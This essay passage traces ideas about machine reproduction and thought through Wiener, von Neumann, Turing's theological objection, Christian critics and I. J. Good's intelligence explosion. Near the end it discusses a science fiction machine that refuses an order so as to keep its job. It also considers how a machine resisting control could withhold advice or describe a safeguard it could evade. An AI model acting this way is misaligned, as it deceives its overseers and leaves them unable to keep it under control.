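No real copy would be this exact, because the averaging has to stop at some point. Wiener made use of this inexactness. With 10,000 independent readings of the noise, the third average in the example would typically be off by about 0.2. If it came to 4.10 instead of 4.24, the copy would compute roughly 0.10 + 2x + 2.90x².

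If the experimenter then uses this copy as the black box for another round, a perfect copy of it would also give 4.10, and an imperfect one would give a figure somewhat above or below 4.10. Later copies have no tendency to return to 4.24. Wiener's process therefore has variation, because the copying is inaccurate, and heredity, because a copy can serve as the original for further copies. He added that the first copy resembles its original only in what it does, while later ones, which are white boxes copied from white boxes, also share the physical structure of the boxes they were copied from.

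As Wiener said, his method gives raw material for evolution. But it does not supply the remaining one of his three facts behind natural selection, which is that some variants survive better than others. A box that works badly is as easy to copy as one that works well, so somebody outside has to choose which to copy. The variation is also narrow, since an error changes the setting of a dial but never adds a new kind of white box.

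### Von Neumann's builder

In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, John von Neumann treated reproduction as a puzzle about complexity. Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. But he observed that a machine that builds another machine must apparently contain a full description of it and a means of carrying that description out. One would therefore expect the builder to be more complicated than what it builds, and each generation to be simpler than the last.

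Von Neumann imagined an automaton in a reservoir where large numbers of elementary parts, of about a dozen kinds, are floating. Arthur Burks, who completed and edited von Neumann's unfinished work on the subject, later described the reservoir as the surface of a lake. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks 1969) lists parts that include switches, girders, sensors, artificial muscles, and devices that join or cut. The automaton's instructions are also made of parts from the lake, in the form of a zigzag chain of girders where an extra girder sticking out at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0.

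Von Neumann described an automaton with three components. Component A reads an instruction and builds whatever the instruction describes. Component B copies instructions without interpreting them. Component C controls the order of events. It has A build the new machine, has B copy the instruction and insert the copy into that machine, and then separates the new machine from the original.

Suppose the instruction describes the machine A + B + C itself. A builds a second A + B + C, B gives it a copy of the instruction, and C releases it. There are now two complete machines, and each can do the same.

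Von Neumann avoided an infinite regress by using the instruction twice. A follows it as directions for building the machine, and B copies it. Because B can copy any instruction, whatever its content, the instruction doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene and B's copying of it to the duplication of genetic material. An accidental change to the instruction would usually be fatal, but sometimes the altered machine could still reproduce and would pass the change on. But he noted that his instruction completely describes the machine, whereas a natural gene probably contains only general cues.

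Von Neumann later replaced the lake with an endless grid of square cells, which is easier to analyze exactly. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, one machine and its tape would need about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the 1950s. The first working version appeared only in 1995. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento simplified the design somewhat but kept the central idea of reading one tape in two ways.

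Religion plays no part in this reasoning. In 1949 lectures quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann did call the existence of living things "a miracle of the first magnitude", but he meant that it was improbable. Parts would hardly ever fall together into an organism by chance. Once one organism exists and can reproduce, there will be many, and he thought that this removed or at least reduced the miracle.

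Wiener knew this work and distinguished his own from it. He wrote that von Neumann had answered a combinatorial question, whether a machine can have enough parts and a complicated enough structure to reproduce itself. Wiener wanted an actual operating procedure. Von Neumann's automaton copies a structure from a description, and the behaviour follows from the structure, while Wiener's apparatus copies behaviour without necessarily reproducing the original structure.

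### Who does the copying?

Wiener's design is open to an objection that von Neumann's avoids. *From Idea to Reality* points out that in Wiener's scheme the behaviour being reproduced plays no active part in its own reproduction, and that extra circuitry does the copying. In the worked example, the black box only responds to noise, as it would to any other input. Somebody else has supplied the noise generator, the multiplier, the averaging device and a blank machine that already contains a box for (x² − 1)/√2.

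Wiener met a different objection when he presented his ideas to philosophers and biochemists. These critics said that machines and living things are too different for any comparison to be more than superficial. They argued that machines are made of iron and brass, whose fine structure has nothing to do with the machines' function, whereas living matter is alive down to its molecules and multiplies using a chemical template. Wiener agreed that the details differ, but replied that rejecting an analogy without proof is as dangerous as asserting one on too little evidence.

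Wiener did, however, draw a parallel that serves as a reply to the objection about extra circuitry. Living reproduction, he wrote, also involves a substrate that could take many forms, and a molecule that already has one of those forms causes the substrate to take it too. A gene needs a suitable supply of chemicals around it, and a virus multiplies using the tissues of its host. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that W. Ross Ashby, another cyberneticist, went further in 1962 and held that reproduction always depends on both a form and its environment. One of his examples was a yawn, which reproduces itself in a roomful of people.

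This reply is enough to show that a process can count as reproduction even if it needs a prepared medium. Von Neumann's automaton needs one too, since it could not reproduce without its lake of parts. But Wiener's design depends on the medium for much more. Von Neumann's automaton produces a second machine with its own builder and copier. The copying equipment in Wiener's design makes a second box but not a second set of equipment, and he did not explain how a box could produce one. His example of the virus is probably the closest parallel, because a virus also relies on machinery that it did not make. Cells are more like von Neumann's automaton, since their genes help to specify the machinery that copies them.

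### What "in his own image" can mean

Together, the two designs refute the assumption Wiener was arguing against. A machine can serve as the pattern for another that does what it does, and in von Neumann's design it can also build that other machine. Making something in one's own image, a phrase Good used a year later for people building an ultraintelligent machine, therefore has a definite meaning in engineering and does not distinguish the living from the lifeless.

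Wiener wanted to go further and treat God's creation of man, the begetting of living things and the reproduction of machines as the same kind of phenomenon. He acknowledged that people would find this disturbing, and compared their discomfort to the reaction against Darwin, which he thought they had largely got over. The comparison may explain why people resist the idea, but it isn't evidence that the idea is true. His construction gives some reason to group machines with living things, since in both an existing pattern shapes new material and later copies inherit errors, but it gives no reason to include God's creation of man.

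Wiener thought an operative image was more than a picture because it can take over its original's work. Theologians such as Augustine and Aquinas agreed that the image of God was not a likeness of appearance, since they located it in the human mind, but they did not mean that a person could stand in for God. Wiener's circuits bear on the verse in Genesis only if "image" has his sense there, and hardly any believer accepts what the verse would then mean. The raw material is a further difficulty, because Wiener's blank machine and von Neumann's floating parts exist before the copying starts, and neither design explains where they came from. In Genesis, God forms Adam from the dust of the ground, but Christians have traditionally held that God made the dust as well.

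## The theological objection: Turing, his critics and religious scientists

Wiener's circuits and von Neumann's automaton do not disprove the religious claim that machines cannot think because thinking requires a soul and only God gives souls. A believer can hold this view while granting that a machine can copy itself, or even do everything that a person does. Turing put this claim first among the nine objections he answered in 1950, and he spent only a few hundred words on it.

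### Two premises and a gap

The objection is that thinking is a function of the immortal soul and that God has given such a soul only to human beings, so no animal or machine can think.

The conclusion that no machine can ever think goes further than the premises. If God has given no machine a soul, it follows only that no machine thinks now. To show that none ever could, the believer must also assume either that God cannot give a machine a soul or that he never will. Most of Turing's reply concerns these unstated assumptions.

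Turing wrote that he could not accept any part of the objection but would try to answer it in theological terms. He first made two remarks that are not really theological. He would have found the argument more convincing if it had classed animals with people, because living things seemed to him to differ more from lifeless ones than people do from other animals. He also asked how Christians regard "the Moslem view that women have no souls", to show how arbitrary a doctrine can look from another faith. Islam does not teach this, and the Quran promises paradise to believing men and women alike. An accurate example would not have helped his argument much, since outsiders can find a doctrine arbitrary whether or not it is true.

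### An elephant with a soul

Turing's main reply accepts almost all of the believer's premises, including an all-powerful God who gives out souls. Turing allowed, as Aquinas had, that God cannot do some things, such as making one equal to two. But he saw no such impossibility in an elephant having a soul, so God must be free to give it one. Anyone who insists that no animal could think is therefore restricting God's omnipotence. Turing's argument depends on that omnipotence, which Wiener had to give up to make the contest between God and the Devil a real one.

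Turing added that God would probably use this power only together with a mutation that gave the elephant a brain good enough to serve its soul. He thought the case of machines had exactly the same form and was merely harder to "swallow", meaning that people think God less likely to find the circumstances suitable. Those circumstances were the subject of the rest of his paper, so the question about souls became one about storage capacity and programming. This is the step for a believer to dispute, because neither premise implies that God gives a soul to whatever has a good enough brain, and Turing offered that idea only as something "we might expect".

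A follower of Aquinas could also object that giving a soul to a machine is different from giving one to an elephant. For Aquinas, a soul makes a body the kind of living thing it is, whereas a clock or a bed is only an arrangement of parts. God could give a soul to the material of a computer, but the result would be a new living creature and no longer a machine. This preserves the conclusion that no machine can think, but only by defining "machine" to exclude anything with a soul. That definition would probably not matter to an engineer whose apparatus had begun to think.

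### Mansions for souls

Turing's wording of the objection contains no accusation that building thinking machines is wrong, yet he answers that accusation in his next reply. This is probably because his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory had described a different religious objection, the belief that any attempt to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence". In Greek myth, Prometheus stole fire from the gods. In 1948 Turing called this objection purely emotional and saw no real need to refute it.

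In 1950 Turing answered the charge that building thinking machines is irreverent. He wrote that people who build them would not be usurping God's power to create souls any more than parents do when they have children. In both cases people are instruments of God's will, "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Wiener took the charge more seriously. He called Prometheus the prototype of the scientist, "a hero but a hero damned", and thought that great achievements require a defiance of the gods that brings its own punishment.

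Turing's comparison with parents is probably the easiest of his replies for a Christian to accept. In August 1950, two months before Turing's paper appeared, Pope Pius XII issued the encyclical *Humani generis*, which let Catholics discuss whether the human body had evolved from earlier living matter but required them to hold that God creates each soul directly. On this view, parents already have the modest role that Turing gave to engineers, so the comparison clears engineers of irreverence. But an engineer might still build a machine that never received a soul, because believers have no doctrine that God gives souls to computers as he does to children.

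### Galileo

Turing then dismissed his own replies as "mere speculation" and said that theological arguments did not much impress him, whatever they were used to support. In Galileo's time, he wrote, people had thought two biblical texts enough to refute Copernicus. In one, the sun stands still for Joshua, and in the other, God lays the foundations of the earth so that it should never move. Turing said the argument looked futile given present knowledge, but conceded that it had made quite a different impression before that knowledge was available.

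A believer can accept, without giving up any doctrine, Turing's suggestions that God could give an elephant a soul and that thinking machines would be mansions for souls God creates. Turing's example of Galileo casts doubt on theological argument in general, but it works best against people who settle questions of physics by quoting scripture, and the objection about souls doesn't quote any. Astronomers also eventually found observational evidence that the earth moves, whereas nobody in 1950 had comparable evidence about thought, so Turing was in effect predicting that it would come. Galileo himself was a Catholic who argued that scripture, properly read, agreed with Copernicus, which makes him an awkward example to use against theology as such.

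Turing also thought the objection was popular because people want to believe that man is superior to the rest of creation, and preferably *necessarily* superior, since then man cannot lose his commanding position. He expected this feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do. He may well have been right about the motive, but a belief can be true even if people have a self-interested motive for holding it.

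### Bringsjord's defence

Philosophers have generally treated the theological objection as the weakest on Turing's list. But in *God, souls, and Turing*, Bringsjord (2010), an AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, concludes that Turing's response fails and that the objection is not easily dismissed.

He seems right that the response fails, if its purpose was to refute the objection. If God is omnipotent, he could give a machine a soul, but it doesn't follow that he ever would. The imitation game cannot settle the matter. If a machine played it perfectly, a believer could say that God had given it a soul, or that it answered well without thinking, and no further questions from the interrogator would help him choose. Turing saw this himself, since he remarked that people who held the theological objection would probably not be interested in any criteria.

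The believer is in a stronger position here than some of Turing's secular critics. They argued that the only way to know a machine thinks is to be that machine. Turing replied that, by the same reasoning, none of us could be sure that other people think. That is uncomfortable for anyone who infers from behaviour that other people have minds, but a believer doesn't need to, because his doctrine holds that every man and woman has a soul.

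All this makes the objection hard to refute and can help believers defend their view, but it gives doubters no reason to accept that thinking belongs to an immortal soul, and Christians themselves disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Soul*, Bjork finds no good grounds for thinking that human-like AI would conflict with biblical teaching on the origin of the soul, human worth or the image of God. He concludes that Christian theology does not depend on limits to what engineers can achieve. Bringsjord may therefore be right about Turing's reply, but that would not make thinking machines any less likely.

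### The dispute in The Times

Turing had already met religious opposition in the newspapers. On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave a lecture in London called *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. He also warned that the idea of thinking like machines suited certain political dogmas and eroded religious beliefs "that have been mainstays of social conduct". He was defending religion for its effects on behaviour, an argument that does not depend on whether people have souls.

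The Times reported the lecture and got a reply from Turing, which it printed on 11 June. He saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field normally covered by the human intellect and eventually compete on equal terms. He thought the comparison about sonnets was a little unfair, because another machine would be the better judge of a machine's sonnet. He also told the paper that the research at Manchester would try to find out how far the machine could think for itself. According to The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950*, this was in no way the laboratory's official purpose.

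Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk of Downside Abbey, answered in a letter that The Times published on 14 June under the heading "The Mechanical Brain". He urged "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves quickly from Turing's programme. He thought even dialectical materialists would feel the need to guard against hostile machines, as the people of Butler's *Erewhon* do. He also asked readers who regarded human beings as free persons to consider how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions, or might come to.

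Trethowan feared what a government might do if it came to think of its citizens as machines. Turing's argument that God could give an elephant a soul does not address that fear. Trethowan's concern was closer to Wiener's worries about people who use machines to control others than to the syllogism that Turing answered the following year.

The letter also brought the Victorian satire *Erewhon* into the dispute, two years before Turing cited the novel in his own talk about machines taking control. His mother recalled that he had been particularly fond of the book in his late teens, so he need not have got the idea from Trethowan.

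Others were not alarmed. The *British Medical Journal*, which printed Jefferson's lecture about two weeks later, said Turing probably did not mean his remark about sonnets "to be taken too seriously". The journal's editor had read the same few newspaper sentences in which a monk saw a danger to the country, and took them as a joke.

### A heretical theory

Turing (1951) used religious vocabulary himself in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. The orthodoxy he attacked was the saying "You cannot make a machine to think for you", which he called a commonplace that people usually accept without question. He proposed a machine that would learn from experience. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain.

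Apart from the title, religion comes into the talk only once. Turing said that building such machines would meet great opposition, "unless we have advanced greatly in religious toleration from the days of Galileo". In 1950 he had used Galileo's time to show that theological arguments fail, and he now used it to warn how people may treat those who ignore such arguments. He then predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. After that he remarked that the machines could sharpen their wits by talking to one another and that there would be no question of their dying, which gave them a form of the immortality that the theological objection had reserved for people.

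It is hard to say how much of this Turing meant. His biographer Andrew Hodges writes in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook that Turing happily called himself a heretic and poked fun at religion in the 1950 paper, if somewhat superficially. Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and doctoral student, remembered that Turing intended the paper less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as propaganda, which may explain why he settled for such a quick answer. Hodges's criticism fits the remark about Muslim women, but it is less fair to the elephant example, which is funny and also exposes a real gap between what God has done and what he could do.

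### A Dominican on government by machine

Another member of a religious order had written about the new machines in a national newspaper half a year before Trethowan. On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* printed Père Dominique Dubarle's review of *Cybernetics*, in which he imagined a governing machine. Dubarle (1907–1987) had trained in mathematical logic. Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique* records that he later became dean of philosophy at the Institut Catholique in Paris and wrote a book on the theology of science. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the earliest reactions in the general press to *Cybernetics*, which had come out only on 22 October.

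Dubarle is full of admiration for the machines in the French text, which the Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021). He thought they probably mattered more than atomic energy and the atomic bomb. One of them could calculate a shell's path in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to land, while a skilled human needed at least two days.

Dubarle thought a governing machine would have difficulty predicting human affairs. They resemble games, he argued, but their rules are incomplete and change as people react to what has just happened. His example was the Gallup poll's failure to predict Truman's win in the American presidential election a few weeks before. A machine could therefore govern by prediction only if something kept the game stable, and he saw only two ways this could happen. Either most players do not understand what is going on, and skilled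 players exploit them and perhaps keep them from understanding, or the players willingly hand their decisions to a privileged few.

Dubarle concluded that the century could bring either endless turbulence or a political monster beside which Hobbes's Leviathan was a pleasant joke. He warned of a world state that would use deliberate injustice to make people happy on average. As a remedy, he suggested that the cyberneticists recruit some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher, but he did not ask for a theologian.

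The religious colouring is very slight. Dubarle wrote that such a world would be worse than hell for every lucid soul (*âme*). In the English version that Wiener printed in 1950, the phrase is "every clear mind", so most English readers never saw the friar mention souls. French writers use *âme* as loosely as English writers use "soul", and the argument would be the same without it and the mention of hell. The translation also loses a secular allusion. Dubarle's "meilleur des mondes" is the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which Wiener translated as "the best of worlds".

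Despite his fears, Dubarle took part in the field. According to Triclot, he belonged to France's first cybernetics society, founded in 1950, and in the early 1960s sat on a committee that settled terms for operational research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations. The French writers who condemned cybernetics outright in those years, as an American mystification, were in the Communist press.

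### Reverent agnosticism

Two years after Turing's paper, Donald MacKay directly addressed the question Turing had raised, whether a machine could have what God gives to people. Neither Trethowan's letter nor Dubarle's review deals with this question. MacKay was a Christian and a British physicist who worked on information and the brain. In *From Mechanism to Mind*, he wrote that it is difficult to see any specifically Christian objection to an artificial mind (MacKay, 1953). He read the paper in November 1952 to the Victoria Institute, a London society for discussing science and Christian belief.

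MacKay preferred the word "artefacts" because people had come to use "machine" for something that by definition has no purposes of its own. One of his examples was a typewriter with 5,000 keys, each printing a whole English word. At first it strikes keys at random. A person or enough ordinary English text then provides signals that make sensible sequences more probable, so that after "eaten my" it becomes more likely to print a word for food. Large language models now learn to predict words in broadly this way. MacKay thought an artefact comparable to the human brain would be too complex to be practical, but he cared about what was possible in principle. He concluded that an artefact could pass any test for a mind that people can specify in terms of activity.

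His reason was that specifying a test exactly amounts, in principle, to specifying a mechanism that can pass it. This is too strong, because Turing had proved that some exactly specified tasks are beyond any machine. One is to determine correctly, for every machine, whether it will ever answer "Yes" to a question. This does not establish a test that only people can pass, however, because nobody has shown that people can do it either.

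MacKay did not claim that an artefact that passed every test would have a mind. He gave the Scottish verdict of "not proven" on whether it could ever be fully human, and compared the question of its consciousness to the old puzzle of how anyone knows that other people are conscious. He then asked whether Christian revelation could settle what argument could not. He reasoned that God permits people to bring new personalities into the world, and he knew of no restriction on how they make the necessary bodies or whether they use protoplasm or copper. He recommended "reverent agnosticism", reverent because personality is a great mystery and agnostic because Christians do not know the answer. He thought it a disservice to the faith to rule out something that God seemed to have left open.

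MacKay also rejected the premise about thinking that Turing had granted for the sake of argument. He doubted that the Bible supports the common picture of the mind as a substance that lives in the body and moves it. The main biblical distinction, as he read it, is between spirit and the whole living organism, mind and body together. People receive spiritual life from God in repentance, he held, and do not have it simply by being human. The Bible does not mention mental life without some sort of body, and he thought the doctrine of the resurrection of the body fitted this. If he was right, thinking is not the work of a separate soul, and a Christian can reject the theological objection on biblical grounds.

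MacKay used the example of an algebra problem written in ink to explain how a mechanism and a mind could belong together. A description of the ink could cover every mark on the page without mentioning algebra. It would not conflict with a description of the problem, because the two use different vocabularies. In the same way, a full physical account of someone's brain would not rule out that the person had made a decision and was responsible for it.

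### The argument at the Victoria Institute

Charles Coulson, a theoretical chemist who chaired the meeting, welcomed this for strategic reasons. When Christians mark out part of the mind as religious territory, he said, every discovery shrinks it. Descartes had ended up placing the soul in the pineal gland, where it could stay only until an anatomist found out what the gland was for. MacKay himself said that defending the dignity of man by looking for things artefacts cannot do was misguided and bound to fail. Turing had said that the theological objection was popular because people wished to keep man superior, and both Coulson and MacKay, as Christians, advised others to give up that wish. The meeting shows that some scientifically minded Christians held this view by 1952, but not how common it was in the churches.

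Martyn Cundy, who sent in written comments, was not persuaded. He considered the powers of machines irrelevant to the Christian doctrine of man, since people make machines and supply any purpose they display. Samuel would say much the same to Wiener in 1960. Cundy thought that reason sets people apart from animals, and he took from C. S. Lewis's book *Miracles* the argument that if the motions of atoms wholly determine my thoughts, I have no reason to suppose that my thoughts are true, including the thought that my brain consists of atoms. He concluded that reason must be more than a mechanism, and he believed it was one of the respects in which God made man in his own image. He accepted that if somebody found mechanical causes for all the reasoning of other people, he would have to stop inferring that they were self-conscious.

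This is the closest the discussion came to the objection Turing had described, although Cundy argued from the nature of reasoning and never mentioned an immortal soul. MacKay replied that an algebra problem is not a product of the chalk on the blackboard. Electricity causes a computer to print its answer, but mathematics determines whether the answer follows. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic, had made a related criticism to Lewis in person in 1948, and he later rewrote the chapter. MacKay's reply shows that a conclusion can have mechanical causes and still be valid, as an adding machine's sums are. It does not explain how reasoning arose, since adding machines give the right answers because people who could already reason designed them to.

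J. T. Aitken, another correspondent, made a point very like Turing's about the elephant. He could imagine artefacts that did everything the human body does, and did it better because they were free of the bias of sin. But "unless God in His wisdom gives that artefact spirit", he wrote, it could never compete with man in glorifying God and enjoying him for ever. Turing had raised the possibility of such a gift ironically, for people whose premises he rejected. MacKay sincerely left room for it and thought other Christians should too. Aitken treated the need for it as a limit on machines, which would fall short of man until God chose to act. MacKay's paper cites Turing's only on ways of making a machine less predictable, so there is no evidence that he or Aitken borrowed the idea, which anyone who believes in an all-powerful God could have reached independently.

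## I. J. Good and the last invention

MacKay and his audience asked whether an artefact could have a mind, but I. J. Good was more interested in what would happen once a machine could outthink everybody. He expected it to design better machines, which would design better ones still. He returned to this argument for about forty years, changing little of his reasoning but completely changing his view of how it would end.

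### A lecture on perceptrons

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was promoting the perceptron, a network of artificial nerve cells that an experimenter could train to tell shapes apart by strengthening the connections behind correct answers. According to *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), Good made the first evaluation of the perceptron, at IBM's request. He lectured on the subject at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, and IBM published the text in June 1959.

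*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is almost entirely about nerve cells and Rosenblatt's mathematics, which didn't much impress Good. In two paragraphs at the end, he argued that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would then clearly occur, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good wrote that this might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

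Good also suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to a "critical size". Like "explosion", the phrase suggests a nuclear chain reaction, which runs away only if the lump of uranium is large enough. If he was right, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, since this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half (about 13 to 30 years). The guess assumed that somebody would succeed within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

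The idea of an intelligence explosion was older than the lecture. In 1965 Good cited three of his earlier writings on it, the oldest of which was a book review from 1951. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat dates the idea later, to talks that Good gave in 1962. But *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's book on AI risk, is the main source for a chapter from 1962 and a note from 1998.

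The chapter, on the social implications of artificial intelligence, appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that Good edited. In the passage that Barrat quotes, the machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to, because their own existence would cause problems. They would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing cheap robots. These problems are much more ordinary than extermination, and Good assumes that people will still be there to take the machines' advice.

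### The argument of 1965

The 1965 paper grew out of the talks of 1962 and another in January 1963. Its opening sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Most of what follows is a theory of how the brain stores memories and meanings, which Good hoped would help people build such a machine. The argument about the explosion takes up one paragraph, and its steps are these:

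1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

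Good's definition of ultraintelligence sets a higher standard than his argument needs. A machine that surpassed everyone at engineering but not at poetry would not be ultraintelligent, yet it could still design its successor. Good's 1959 version of the argument required only a machine that was capable enough at design, and it is stronger because the process could start earlier. AI systems have now begun to do some of the work of designing their successors.

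Designing machines is an intellectual activity, but building them also takes materials, factories and experiments. Good knew this, and he expected people to reach the right design by successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. He also thought the first machine would need an instructor to teach it by reward and punishment, much as one teaches a child. A cleverer designer may need fewer experiments, but each still takes time. Educating every new machine, if that is necessary, would take time too, although Good hoped that a machine with a good command of language would learn quickly.

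The phrase "even better machines" could mean machines better than people can design, or machines better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. By definition, the machine is better than any person at design, so it should be able to design the first kind. For the second, suppose that the machine is about the best that human designers could manage. Then anything better than their best is also better than the machine, and the machine is more likely than they are to find it, if it exists. Some tasks leave no room for improvement. In tick-tack-toe, one of Wiener's examples of a game with a complete theory, a genius cannot beat a careful child. Machine design surely has more room for improvement than tick-tack-toe, but the definition of ultraintelligence doesn't establish how much.

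Good answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that, for twice the cost, the machine could be ultraintelligent. He didn't explain why doubling the cost would be enough, and more hardware does not always produce more intelligence. Elsewhere in the paper he mentioned that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. The speed of electronics gave him a better argument, since he expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times as fast as the brain does.

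The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself out of all recognition by acquiring new equipment. That answers the machine's worry about unemployment, but a machine that disobeys an order so that it can keep its job is not docile. The story therefore challenges Good's proviso about control more than his prediction of an intelligence explosion.

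### Gains that compound and gains that shrink

Even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements may not add up to an explosion. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and its successor scores 110. The table shows two ways the series could continue: each machine is 10 per cent better than the one that designed it, or each gain is half the size of the one before.

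| Machine | Each 10 per cent better | Each gain half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 |
| 2nd | 110 | 110 |
| 3rd | 121 | 115 |
| 4th | 133.1 | 117.5 |
| 5th | 146.4 | 118.75 |
| 11th | 259.4 | 119.98 |
| 51st | 11,739 | just under 120 |

Everything Good said before he mentioned the explosion is true of both series. In each, every machine is a far better designer than any person and designs a machine better than itself. Only the compounding series produces an explosion, and the definition of ultraintelligence gives no reason to expect that series rather than the other. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong.

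Whether the gains grow or shrink depends on the ratio of each gain to the one before it, which is 1.1 in the compounding series and 0.5 in the shrinking series. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction grows only if each fission sets off more than one other on average. If the ratio in machine design stays at r, below 1, the gains after the first machine can never total more than 10/(1 − r), which is 20 when r is 0.5.

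There are reasons to expect either kind of series. Designers tend to find the easy improvements early, and if the remaining ones get harder faster than the machines get better, the gains shrink. But a machine may also improve the way it makes improvements. Good had described something like this in 1959, in a definition of learning that he did not connect with the explosion. He wrote that an organisation learns if experience leads it to change its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method for making those changes is also a procedure, "of type II", which the organisation can learn to improve too. Learning of this second kind could keep the ratio above 1, but whether it would depends on the machines.

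Shrinking gains can still add up to a large total. With a ratio of 0.9 the series levels off at 200, and with a ratio of 0.99 it levels off at 1,100, eleven times the ability of a machine that was already far beyond any human designer. Good's claim that machines would leave human intelligence far behind can therefore be true without an explosion, and it is true by definition as soon as the first ultraintelligent machine exists.

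The time between generations also matters. If each machine takes a year to design and build its successor, gains of 10 per cent double the machines' ability in a little over seven years, which is fast but leaves people some time to react. If each takes a week, the same doubling takes less than two months. All these figures also assume that design ability can be measured on a single scale, which may not be possible.

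Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make does not depend on an intelligence explosion, although he gave the explosion as the reason for it in his conclusions. If a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, it surpasses them at inventing things. A single machine might not be able to invent everything people wanted, but they could build copies of it. People would then never need to invent anything again, even if the machine could not design a better one. They might still want to, as people still play chess against each other even though computers play it better.

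### Docile enough to tell us

Good's condition that the machine be docile applies to his claim that it would be the last invention people need to make, but not to his prediction of an intelligence explosion. A disobedient machine could design its successors as well as an obedient one could, but its makers would still need to invent a way to control it.

In 1959 Good left it to people to give the machines the aim of serving them, but six years later he had the machine tell people how to control it. The reason for the change is that working out how to control a machine is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be better at it than anyone else.

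People would have to trust the machine's advice on how to control it. A machine that resisted control could withhold that advice, or describe a safeguard that it could get around. The advice may be of little use unless people can already tell that the machine is honest, and being able to tell would mean they had solved a good part of the problem without its help.

The proviso still has some use, because it requires only that the machine be docile enough to answer a question, not that it obey in every situation forever. People might ask a fairly modest machine how to control a more powerful one and then check its answer, since checking a solution is often easier than finding it. But they would need time to ask, check and build the safeguards before the more powerful machine arrived. Good's earlier remarks about the transition are therefore more important than they look. If the transition from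 no very good machine to a great many exceedingly good ones is very short, people may have no suitable machine to consult until it is too late to use its advice.

### The god from the machine

Good promised at the start of the 1965 paper to "take more of the magic out of the brain". He believed the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he did not presume to guess what principles the ultraintelligent designers of later machines would use. A few lines after his promise, he described the machine as a god: "But probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image."

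In context, the sentence is a prediction about engineering: people will probably copy some features of the brain in the first machine, whatever its successors look like, because they know only one example of intelligence. Wiener had applied the words "in his own image" to machines that copy machines, but Good meant a machine that works partly like a person. The prediction would remain in the surrounding sentences without the religious phrase. It was a good prediction, since neural networks became the main method of AI.

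The sentence is also a fairly elaborate joke. It reverses Genesis by having man make the god, and it takes "deus ex machina" literally, since this god comes out of a machine. Good often joked in technical papers. The 1959 report has the motto "I think, therefore I am Brain" under a quotation from a neurologist called Brain. When a colleague proposed simulating the nervous systems of simple animals, Good admitted to being "rather shaken" by the idea of a large steel lobster wandering around Westchester County.

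The joke fits the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, because a *deus ex machina* rescues characters who cannot rescue themselves, and Good had just written that human survival depended on the machine. He explained little about what people needed rescuing from. Barrat suggests the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, and Good later connected the sentence with the Cold War, but the paper mentions only problems created by "microbes and men". Nor did Good show that people could not solve these problems without the machine. The image of a rescuing god makes that claim feel natural without supporting it. Aristotle complained that playwrights used the device in place of an ending that came out of the plot, and one could make a similar complaint here.

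Good's opening sentence gives a reason to build the machine, while his proviso about docility gives a reason for caution. The two are compatible because he claimed only that people need the machine to survive, not that having it would be enough.

### Salvation, doom and a megakeynes

The outcomes Good described resemble those of a religious prophecy such as the Last Judgement, though they depend largely on how the machines behave rather than on human sin. In 1959 he wrote of Utopia or extermination. In 1965 he wrote that the human race had a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but he also raised "the opposite possibility", that it would become redundant.

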